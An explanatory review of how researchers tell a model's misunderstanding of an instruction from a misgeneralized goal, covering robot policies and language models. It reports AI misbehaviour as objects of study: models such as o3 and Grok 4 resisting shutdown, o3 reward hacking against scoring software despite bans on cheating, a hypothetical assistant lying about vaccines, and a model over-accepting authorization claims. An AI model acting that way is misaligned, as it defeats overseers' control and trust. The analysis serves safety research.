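The evidence for the two halves of Shah and colleagues' definition therefore comes from different failures. OpenVLA's failures on paraphrased instructions can be repaired quickly, but there is no record of it competently doing something else instead. When π0.5 fails on moved objects, it steers to the wrong object and picks it up, which is competent behavior, but a quick repair has not been demonstrated.

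The new training also corrected only the distinctions its examples exposed. When an instruction on LIBERO-Spatial named a new destination, the official π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs, while the policy trained on paired scenes did so in 3. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, both policies still took the bowl. Every LIBERO-Spatial instruction in the training data names that bowl as the object to pick up, so neither policy needed to use the object's name during training.

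## How is misunderstanding told from a wrong goal in language models?

With a language model, unlike the robot policies described so far, an experimenter can state in the prompt which of several requests matters most, and can ask the model afterwards whether it did what the user wanted. Shah and colleagues did neither when the language model Gopher, told to evaluate 6 + 2, asked "What's 6?"

### A redundant question

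Shah and colleagues treated the ten examples in Gopher's prompt, each with two unknown values, as its training. They then tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right values and then answered, so it had not simply copied the two-question pattern. With none, it still asked a redundant question, received the reply "6", and correctly answered 8. They call this a wrong goal because Gopher could still ask for values and evaluate expressions, and its behavior in every condition fits the goal of asking at least one question.

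Misreading the task could explain Gopher's redundant questions just as well. The prompt describes a computer that handles "zero or more unknown variables", but in all ten examples the computer starts with a question. Someone who trusted the examples more than the description would conclude that the user wants a question first. If Gopher read the prompt this way, it was doing the task as it understood it. Adding an example with no unknowns might well stop the redundant questions, but it wouldn't distinguish a misreading from a wrong goal, because it would correct either one.

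Shah and colleagues' imaginary scheduling assistant is a much clearer case. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learned to book restaurants for a user who liked meeting her friends there. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to talk her out of it, eventually by making a false claim about vaccines. An assistant that had misunderstood her request would have no reason to argue against it.

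### Failures that come from the scoring

Real cases are rarely so clear, and some reported failures are not failures. Sclar and colleagues (2023), among others, raised the concern that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a language model's benchmark score. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each prompt, to find out how much of this effect comes from the scoring.

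A common automatic method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, instead of checking the answer it writes. By this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model instead compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the automatic scorer already recognizes equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little with the prompt under either scoring method.

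Hua and colleagues' conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation holds for average accuracy but less well for single questions. Human raters marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 27% of the questions, and 48% on the difficult GPQA Diamond benchmark, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was right. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the models always chose the most probable next word, and the changes must largely cancel out in the average. A user who asks a question once may get a wrong answer because of its wording, at least from these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

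Another way to locate a failure is to score an answer's content separately from its format, much as the robot experiments separated choice from completion. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and required each answer as JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The table gives results for three of the models under the base prompt and three rewordings.

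| Model | Prompt | Answers with readable JSON (%) | Same category as under the base prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 98.6 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewording 1 | 31.2 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewording 2 | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewording 3 | 30.9 | 95.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Base | 94.7 | |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Rewording 1 | 14.8 | 82.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Rewording 2 | 27.8 | 91.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Rewording 3 | 96.0 | 93.9 |
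| Olmo-3-7B | Base | 38.2 | |
| Olmo-3-7B | Rewording 1 | 28.9 | 20.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Rewording 2 | 88.6 | 30.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Rewording 3 | 14.1 | 35.4 |

Qwen2.5 kept choosing the same categories even when rewording the prompt led it to produce malformed JSON. Maiti and Chowdhury infer that it still understood the task and failed only at the formatting. But their rewordings did not quite preserve the instruction. One field of the answer had to hold three phrases from the news item. The base prompt and the second rewording call this field a list, but the first and third rewordings, which broke Qwen2.5's output, never use the word "list". In the published example, Qwen2.5 wrote the three phrases one after another without making them a list. It may therefore have been following a vaguer instruction. The missing word can't explain LLaMA-3's failures, which came with the first and second rewordings.

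Olmo-3 seems to be an exception because its categories also changed under rewording, but this is weak evidence that rewording changed how it understood the task. Even when it received the identical base prompt three times, it gave the same category every time for only 34% of the items.

### Answering from the form of a sentence

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest language-model counterpart to a target that depends on wording. It studies syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follow the same template, and a model answered "France" to both.

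To study this in a controlled experiment, they trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements of fact. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, always appeared in its own template. They then changed the words, the template or both. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original fact.

| Test sentence | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
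| Training wording | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Synonyms in the same template | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Antonyms in the same template | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Random words in the same template | 24 | 22 | 13 |
| Paraphrase in a new template | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Training wording for another kind of fact | 42 | 51 | 40 |

Replacing words with their opposites did almost no harm, so the meaning of those words had little effect on the models. Random words did a lot of harm, so the template alone was not enough, and the Paris example is unusual. The antonyms may have done little harm because opposites tend to occur in similar contexts, which can lead a network to represent them similarly.

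Shaib and colleagues also deliberately removed from the training statements any hint of which kind of fact each one expressed. A statement about a country, for instance, said only that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" it. The only clues to the answer were the subject's name and the form of the sentence. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can base its answers on form when meaning doesn't help, much like a robot policy that has one fixed sentence per task, but not that a model would rely on form rather than meaning when the words also carry the information.

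The researchers looked for the same habit in models that had already completed ordinary training. On Sentiment140, where a model judges the feeling expressed in a short text, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms was 85% for prompts they classed as familiar and 48% for unfamiliar ones. But they sorted the prompts by whether the model had answered the original version correctly, and a slightly altered copy of a prompt that already failed will probably fail again, whatever the cause.

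OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on the familiar prompts also fell to 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. Under the study's classification, this drop looks more like reliance on particular words than on syntax. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that those models were trained on the same templates.

### Would a confused model let itself be shut down?

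In all these experiments, wrong answers were simply errors, but a dispute over shutdown began when a model's behaviour looked like a refusal to obey. Palisade Research, an organization that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, prevented the shutdown. They may have been trying to stay on, or they may have interpreted finishing the problems as the user's priority.

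Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, repeats the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro with several wordings. Palisade published a follow-up with further wordings. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the rates from the later paper by Schlatter and colleagues, which covers 13 models. Under the original instructions, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

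| What the prompt said about shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once (%), Google DeepMind | Grok 4 resisted (%), Palisade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7 | 88–95 (range for the three models) |
| Allow it | 84 | 72 |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | not tested | 67 |
| It takes priority over all other instructions | 100 | 2 |
| It takes priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100 | not tested |
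| Nothing in advance, with shutdown requested only after the task | 100 | not tested |

The two columns measure different things. Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model went on to answer later problems. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it resisted in the other 93% of runs, since it might have tried to save its answers before complying.

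A plain request to allow shutdown was enough for two of the three models Palisade tested, lowering resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5. o3 and o4-mini did not resist at all under Google DeepMind's clearest wordings. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original instructions were ambiguous and that Gemini was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be the main task. When they tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own setup, those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written. They see this as further evidence of how strongly the models respond to wording, and as evidence against a robust drive for self-preservation.

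When a clearer instruction stops the behavior, inferring that the model was confused means assuming that the instruction only supplied information. Stating that shutdown takes priority over everything else does tell the model which request to follow, but it also makes the shutdown request more forceful. A model that had understood the weaker request but gave more weight to finishing the problems would also comply once the request became forceful enough.

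A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but an explicit order outweighs that reasoning. One of the investigators replied that such reasoning depends on the task and needs no general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that this task-bound reasoning is the worry, because staying on is useful for almost any task. The two mostly agree about what the model did but disagree about whether it is evidence of a dangerous tendency.

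Palisade's shutdown-resistance rates for Grok 4 can help show whether a stronger instruction works by adding information or by adding force. An instruction to allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task already gives shutdown priority over the task. If Grok 4 had only been unsure about that priority, its resistance should have largely disappeared, but it stayed at 67%. Giving shutdown priority over literally any other instruction added little information, yet resistance fell to 2%. This pattern fits a competing aim better than confusion. GPT-5 and o3 stopped resisting after the first plain request, which fits either confusion or a weak preference.

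Thorstad cautions that the result comes from one task, in which continuing would do no serious harm, and that the problem largely persisted in only one of the 13 models, Grok 4.

Some of Gemini's failures do look like misunderstandings. It sometimes did nothing after the shutdown message because, according to its written reasoning, this was how to accept being shut down. Google DeepMind counted these runs as non-compliant and added an instruction to keep asking for problems. Because the final prompt explained both which request had priority and how to comply, the experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed to the rise from 84% to 100%.

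Some failures remained when the prompt simply told Gemini to allow shutdown. In 89% of them, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour, but these runs are consistent with Gemini having misread the task.

All three of Google DeepMind's models complied every time when the shutdown request came after the maths was finished. This counts against the models strongly preferring to stay on for its own sake, but not against them avoiding shutdown to finish a task. Compliance after the warning about replacement is also limited evidence, because the models may have recognized the scenario as a test.

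Shah and colleagues count a better prompt as tuning, so under their definition, a model that complies with a clearer instruction was already capable of complying. Goal misgeneralization requires that capability, so the successful clarification can't rule it out. Goal misgeneralization also requires that the behaviour fit a goal other than the intended one. This condition is harder to meet because the user did ask for the maths problems.

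### Asking the model what the user wanted

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, checked more directly whether a model understood what its user wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases where models got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program but planned to look up the answer the scoring software had already calculated. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

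A correct answer shows that the model can recognize the conflict when someone points to it. This rules out the explanation METR gives for older cases, such as the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of what people meant by playing. But it does not show that the model used this knowledge when it chose the plan. The information may have been available without affecting the behaviour, like the requested object's name in a robot policy's internal vectors. The question may also suggest its own answer, so a fair check should include honest solutions and test whether the model answers "yes" to those.

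A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it misunderstood the request or pursued a wrong goal. With help from OpenAI, METR ran an automatic classifier over the reasoning behind o3's past answers and read the cases it flagged. These contained explicit reasoning about exploiting the scoring, so the exploits were not accidents. But a model can plan an exploit without considering whether the user would object.

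On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its behaviour had been what the user wanted. It may have sincerely misunderstood the user, or its report may have been inaccurate, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Neither a "yes" nor a "no" is therefore enough to establish whether a model was confused or had a wrong goal.

METR also varied the instructions on a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, with 20 runs per wording. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned one in 14 of 20 runs (95% interval about 48% to 85%).

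Here a clearer instruction failed, unlike in most of the shutdown experiments. If o3 had simply been unsure whether exploits were allowed, a ban on cheating should have reduced them sharply. This result and the ten "no" answers are together better evidence of a wrong goal than anything in the shutdown dispute. But the two results come from different tasks, and o3 did not recognize the conflict on every task. METR also notes that models may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and that o3 may not have believed the story about the scientists. Researchers could run a stronger experiment by asking o3 the question about the same runs in which the clear ban failed.

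One task that METR studied allowed only a small set of programming operations, but models often used forbidden ones and scored well. METR could not tell whether the models had learned that breaking the rule is rewarded or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its count of reward hacking. An experimenter could ask the model to list the permitted operations just before it writes its program. If the model listed them correctly and then used a forbidden one, forgetting would be a poor explanation.

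Limits on what a model may access raise the same problem. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A model that does this may believe the claim, or it may give the limit too little weight. To test which, an experimenter could keep the limit fixed and separately vary how precisely the prompt defines it and how forcefully the prompt states it. A model that had misunderstood its permissions should violate the limit less when the definition is more precise. If only more forceful wording stopped the violations, as it did for Grok 4, misunderstanding would be a less likely cause.

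## Can behaviour alone settle the question, and does the answer change what to do?

Several of the tests described so far don't show whether the robot misread a word or had the wrong goal. Collecting more runs isn't enough to settle this. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that no amount of observed behaviour can single out one goal unless the observer also assumes something about how the system pursues its goals.

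### One behaviour, many goals

Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour with whatever skill or clumsiness the person has. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if:

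p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows the person's policy π completely, and so would learn nothing by watching for longer, cannot rule out any reward function from π alone. Every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs π.

Observers can often get around this kind of result with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and they construct absurd pairs that are hardly more complex than π itself by this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner contains π. In another, the person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

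Reversing both halves of a pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. If −p is the planner that treats R as p would treat −R, then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A robot that is trying to get a bowl and plans well behaves exactly like one that is trying to avoid the bowl and plans as badly as possible. The two explanations are about equally simple, so Occam's razor doesn't favour either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because human judgements of irrationality are detailed and vary between cultures. This part of their argument is less secure, because a detailed account may still be the shortest way to produce a complicated behaviour. Occam's razor might therefore favour a sensible account over the absurd ones, though it still couldn't favour that account over its reverse.

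### Two accounts of the wrong bowl

In the scene with two bowls, one on a stove and one on a wooden cabinet, the same ambiguity would arise if a robot took the stove bowl whenever the instruction named the cabinet. This case is hypothetical, since Kurihara and Sunamoto never saw GR00T N1.7 make that mistake with "wooden cabinet" or any of its five synonyms.

Write w for the landmark word in the instruction and t(w) for the bowl that the robot takes. On one account, the robot plans well but has a wording-keyed target, so its goal is simply t(w). On the other, its goal is the bowl that the speaker names, but it mistakes w for another word, q(w), before it plans. Let b(v) be the bowl that a word v really identifies. The two accounts fit the same runs whenever:

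t(w) = b(q(w))

For any choices an observer records, some q satisfies this equation, provided each bowl has at least one word that identifies it. Here q("cabinet") = "stove" is enough. Unlike the absurd pairs, both accounts are sensible, and they are similar in length.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) divides an agent into preferences, beliefs and biases instead of a planner and a reward. In those terms, the second robot has the right preference but a false belief about a word. Armstrong expects that any quantity an observer can easily extract from a policy will usually mix all three.

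### Assuming competence

One reply is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which behaviour alone can't supply. An experimenter may assume, for example, that a robot isn't trying to miss a bowl it grips in nearly every canonical run. Few people would object to that assumption, and it rules out the reversed account.

Making an assumption about the robot's understanding or its goal doesn't help in the cabinet case. If the experimenter assumes that the robot reads words competently, the wrong bowl must be due to a wrong goal. If the experimenter assumes that training gave it the intended goal, the robot must have misread the word. Either way, the assumption determines the explanation, and the run adds no evidence about which explanation is correct.

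Armstrong describes two possibilities. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases would let a program sort the rest correctly. In the pessimistic one, the categories are so entangled that the labels help only with cases close to the examples, and a more intelligent program would do no better. Robot failures seem to include cases of both kinds. Most people would call a dropped bowl a failure of skill, but that agreement doesn't help explain why GR00T N1.7 does worse with synonyms for "ramekin" than with nonsense.

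A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a bias may affect one more than the other. METR made this kind of comparison when it asked o3 about its own plan. The comparison isn't possible for a robot policy that outputs only movements, because it can't express approval or disapproval.

### Trying new situations

An experimenter can also look for situations where the two accounts predict different actions. CoinRun is again a precedent. The agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of moving right and the goal of reaching the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these, and the results favoured moving right.

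The experimenter could change the robot's task to opening the cabinet. If the robot always mistakes "cabinet" for "stove", it should go to the stove. A rule that ties "cabinet" to the stove bowl does not imply this. If the robot opens the cabinet correctly, a defender of the misreading account can reply that it mistakes the word only in sentences about bowls. If it goes to the stove, a defender of the wording-keyed account can extend the rule to every task.

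Repairs like these are always possible, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds however many new scenes are tested. New scenes can still distinguish between two accounts if their defenders commit to t and q beforehand. An account may fit every run, but it has predicted nothing if its defenders must add a new exception after each experiment.

At some point the two explanations may no longer differ in substance. Suppose "cabinet" sends the robot to the stove in every task and with every added hint. We would predict the same behaviour whether we said that the robot takes the word to mean "stove" or that the word makes the stove its target.

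The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such accounts to a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the probability of that theory relative to general relativity, but in physics this is harmless because both give the right predictions. The post considers the same problem serious for human preferences, because an AI built to maximize the wrong set could do great damage even if that set fit everything the person had done as well as the right one did.

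That danger mostly disappears for a robot, because nobody plans to build a machine that serves the robot's own goal, and the user already knows which bowl the robot should have taken. People need an account of the failure so they can predict what the robot will do on the next run and have some idea of how to fix the problem.

### Looking inside

Two systems that behave identically on every input may still work differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but if she decides by an algorithm, its code could show whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

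This works only if a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards is one. A neural network has no such labels, so experimenters must work out what its vectors represent, and the earlier experiments with decoding, replacement and removal show how difficult that is. Some policies predict actions as well as video of what will happen next, which might make them easier to interpret. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested whether this video helps predict errors when the scene and the proposed actions are already known. It found no measurable benefit, but the two models that labelled the videos were too unreliable to support a conclusion.

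Unlike behaviour, internal evidence can show how the robot would respond to a change in its parts. If replacing the signal for "cabinet" at an early stage also corrects the robot in other tasks, it becomes more plausible that the robot misreads the word. Two accounts that predict the same results for every input, every internal change and every course of further training would not differ on any fact.

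### Policies that learn by imitation

Langosco and colleagues write that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a network learns to reproduce given answers. Their example is the adversarial image, an image altered slightly to fool a classifier. Researchers still disagreed about whether such errors were defects in the classifier or came from features it had learned to use. The division is clearer in reinforcement learning, because capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to the reward.

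Imitation learning is supervised learning: the policy is trained to reproduce recorded actions, without a reward. The people who recorded the demonstrations had a goal, but the training error measures only how closely the policy's movements match the recorded ones. The policy may therefore have no separate part that holds a goal, in which case an observer who attributes a goal to the policy is summarizing its behaviour.

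Langosco and colleagues also list training varied enough to produce robust skills as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, and many robot policies may not meet it. They write that without such training, agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. Dozens of demonstrations from nearly the same starting scene provide little variety. π0.5 steers towards objects that have moved by 10 cm, so it hasn't merely memorized movements, but this takes far less skill than the CoinRun agent needed to cross levels it had never encountered.

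A wrong goal can also look like a missing capability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that relied on rulers to recognize malignant tumours and so will fail to predict malignancy on more varied images. Similarly, a robot whose goal is tied to particular wording will appear unable to understand synonyms. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher whom Hadshar interviewed, said that examples at the time showed only behaviour, and that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

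Hadshar infers that systems with badly misgeneralized goals are unlikely to reach users if their capabilities fail too. This depends on whether the tests before release reveal those failures. A policy that scores 97% on canonical instructions would pass any test that used only those instructions.

### Does better capability help?

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a practical reason for distinguishing the two kinds of failure. They consider a policy with two learned models, one that predicts how actions will change the world and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. Improving the first model usually reduces incompetent behaviour. But if the second is systematically wrong, improving the first makes the policy better at reaching the wrong outcome.

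Suppose a robot chooses the requested bowl with probability c, then finishes the task with whichever bowl it chose with probability e. It does the requested task with probability c·e and the wrong one with probability (1 − c)·e. If c is 0.1 and better training of the gripper raises e from 0.7 to 0.95, success rises only from 7% to 9.5%, while completed wrong tasks rise from 63% to 85.5%.

This supports Ngo and colleagues' warning, but the calculation doesn't depend on why the robot chose the wrong bowl. With a better gripper, a robot that misread "cabinet" would also fetch the wrong bowl more reliably. To decide whether to work on the gripper, an engineer needs to measure choice and completion separately, but doesn't need to know whether the robot had a wrong goal.

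The cause matters more for other changes. The table gives the effects one would expect on a robot that takes the wrong bowl.

| Change | If the robot misreads the word | If the word directly selects the wrong bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Better grasping | It completes the wrong task more often | It completes the wrong task more often |
| A better language model, with no new robot demonstrations | The error may disappear | The error probably remains |
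| A clarification from the user | The error may disappear if the robot can use longer instructions | The error probably remains |
| Demonstrations that pair varied words with the right bowls | The error should become rarer | The error should become rarer |

The last change works whether the system misunderstood the instruction or learned the wrong goal, so it is the safest choice for someone who can't tell which happened. It may require altering only a small share of the training data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably in the test levels. The proportion needed for robots could be quite different, because a CoinRun agent practises on far more levels than most robot policies have demonstrations.

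### Is competent failure more dangerous?

Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence, but their argument is weaker for a robot arm at a table. An arm that thrashes about beside a hot pan may do more harm than one that neatly moves the wrong bowl. Competent errors can still be dangerous, though, because they look normal. A person who would see that an arm has stalled may not notice that it has switched on the wrong burner.

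The argument is stronger for more capable systems, because a mistake they carry out competently can do more damage. It also depends on whether the system persists when someone tries to stop it. A robot that fetches the wrong bowl and stops is easy to correct, but one that reaches around a person's hand to get the bowl is not. Calling the error a "wrong goal" suggests this persistence but doesn't establish it, since a policy can steer skilfully to the wrong object and still be unable to cope with interference.

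A competent misreading can be as harmful as a wrong goal on any one occasion. But a user who can say "no, the other one" can correct a misreading afterwards, if the robot takes that as information about what the user wants. This advantage doesn't exist for a policy that receives one fixed sentence per run.

### Naming the faulty part

These difficulties are a reason to identify which part of the system fails instead of classifying the failure as poor understanding or a wrong goal. For GR00T N1.7's cabinet failures, "the connector handles unfamiliar landmark words badly" suggests a repair in a way that "capability failure" doesn't. The system also may not have a single goal. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

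Even so, the faulty part can be hard to identify. Retraining the connector fixed the cabinet failures, but they may have begun elsewhere. Kurihara and Sunamoto had kept the language part frozen, yet they cite research on five model designs that attributes adaptation to changed instructions to that part.

The description "It goes to the object's usual place" predicts what the robot will do when two objects swap positions, and anyone can check it without inspecting the network. An engineer repairing the policy needs to know about the connector, but naming that component doesn't tell a person standing next to the robot where the arm will go.
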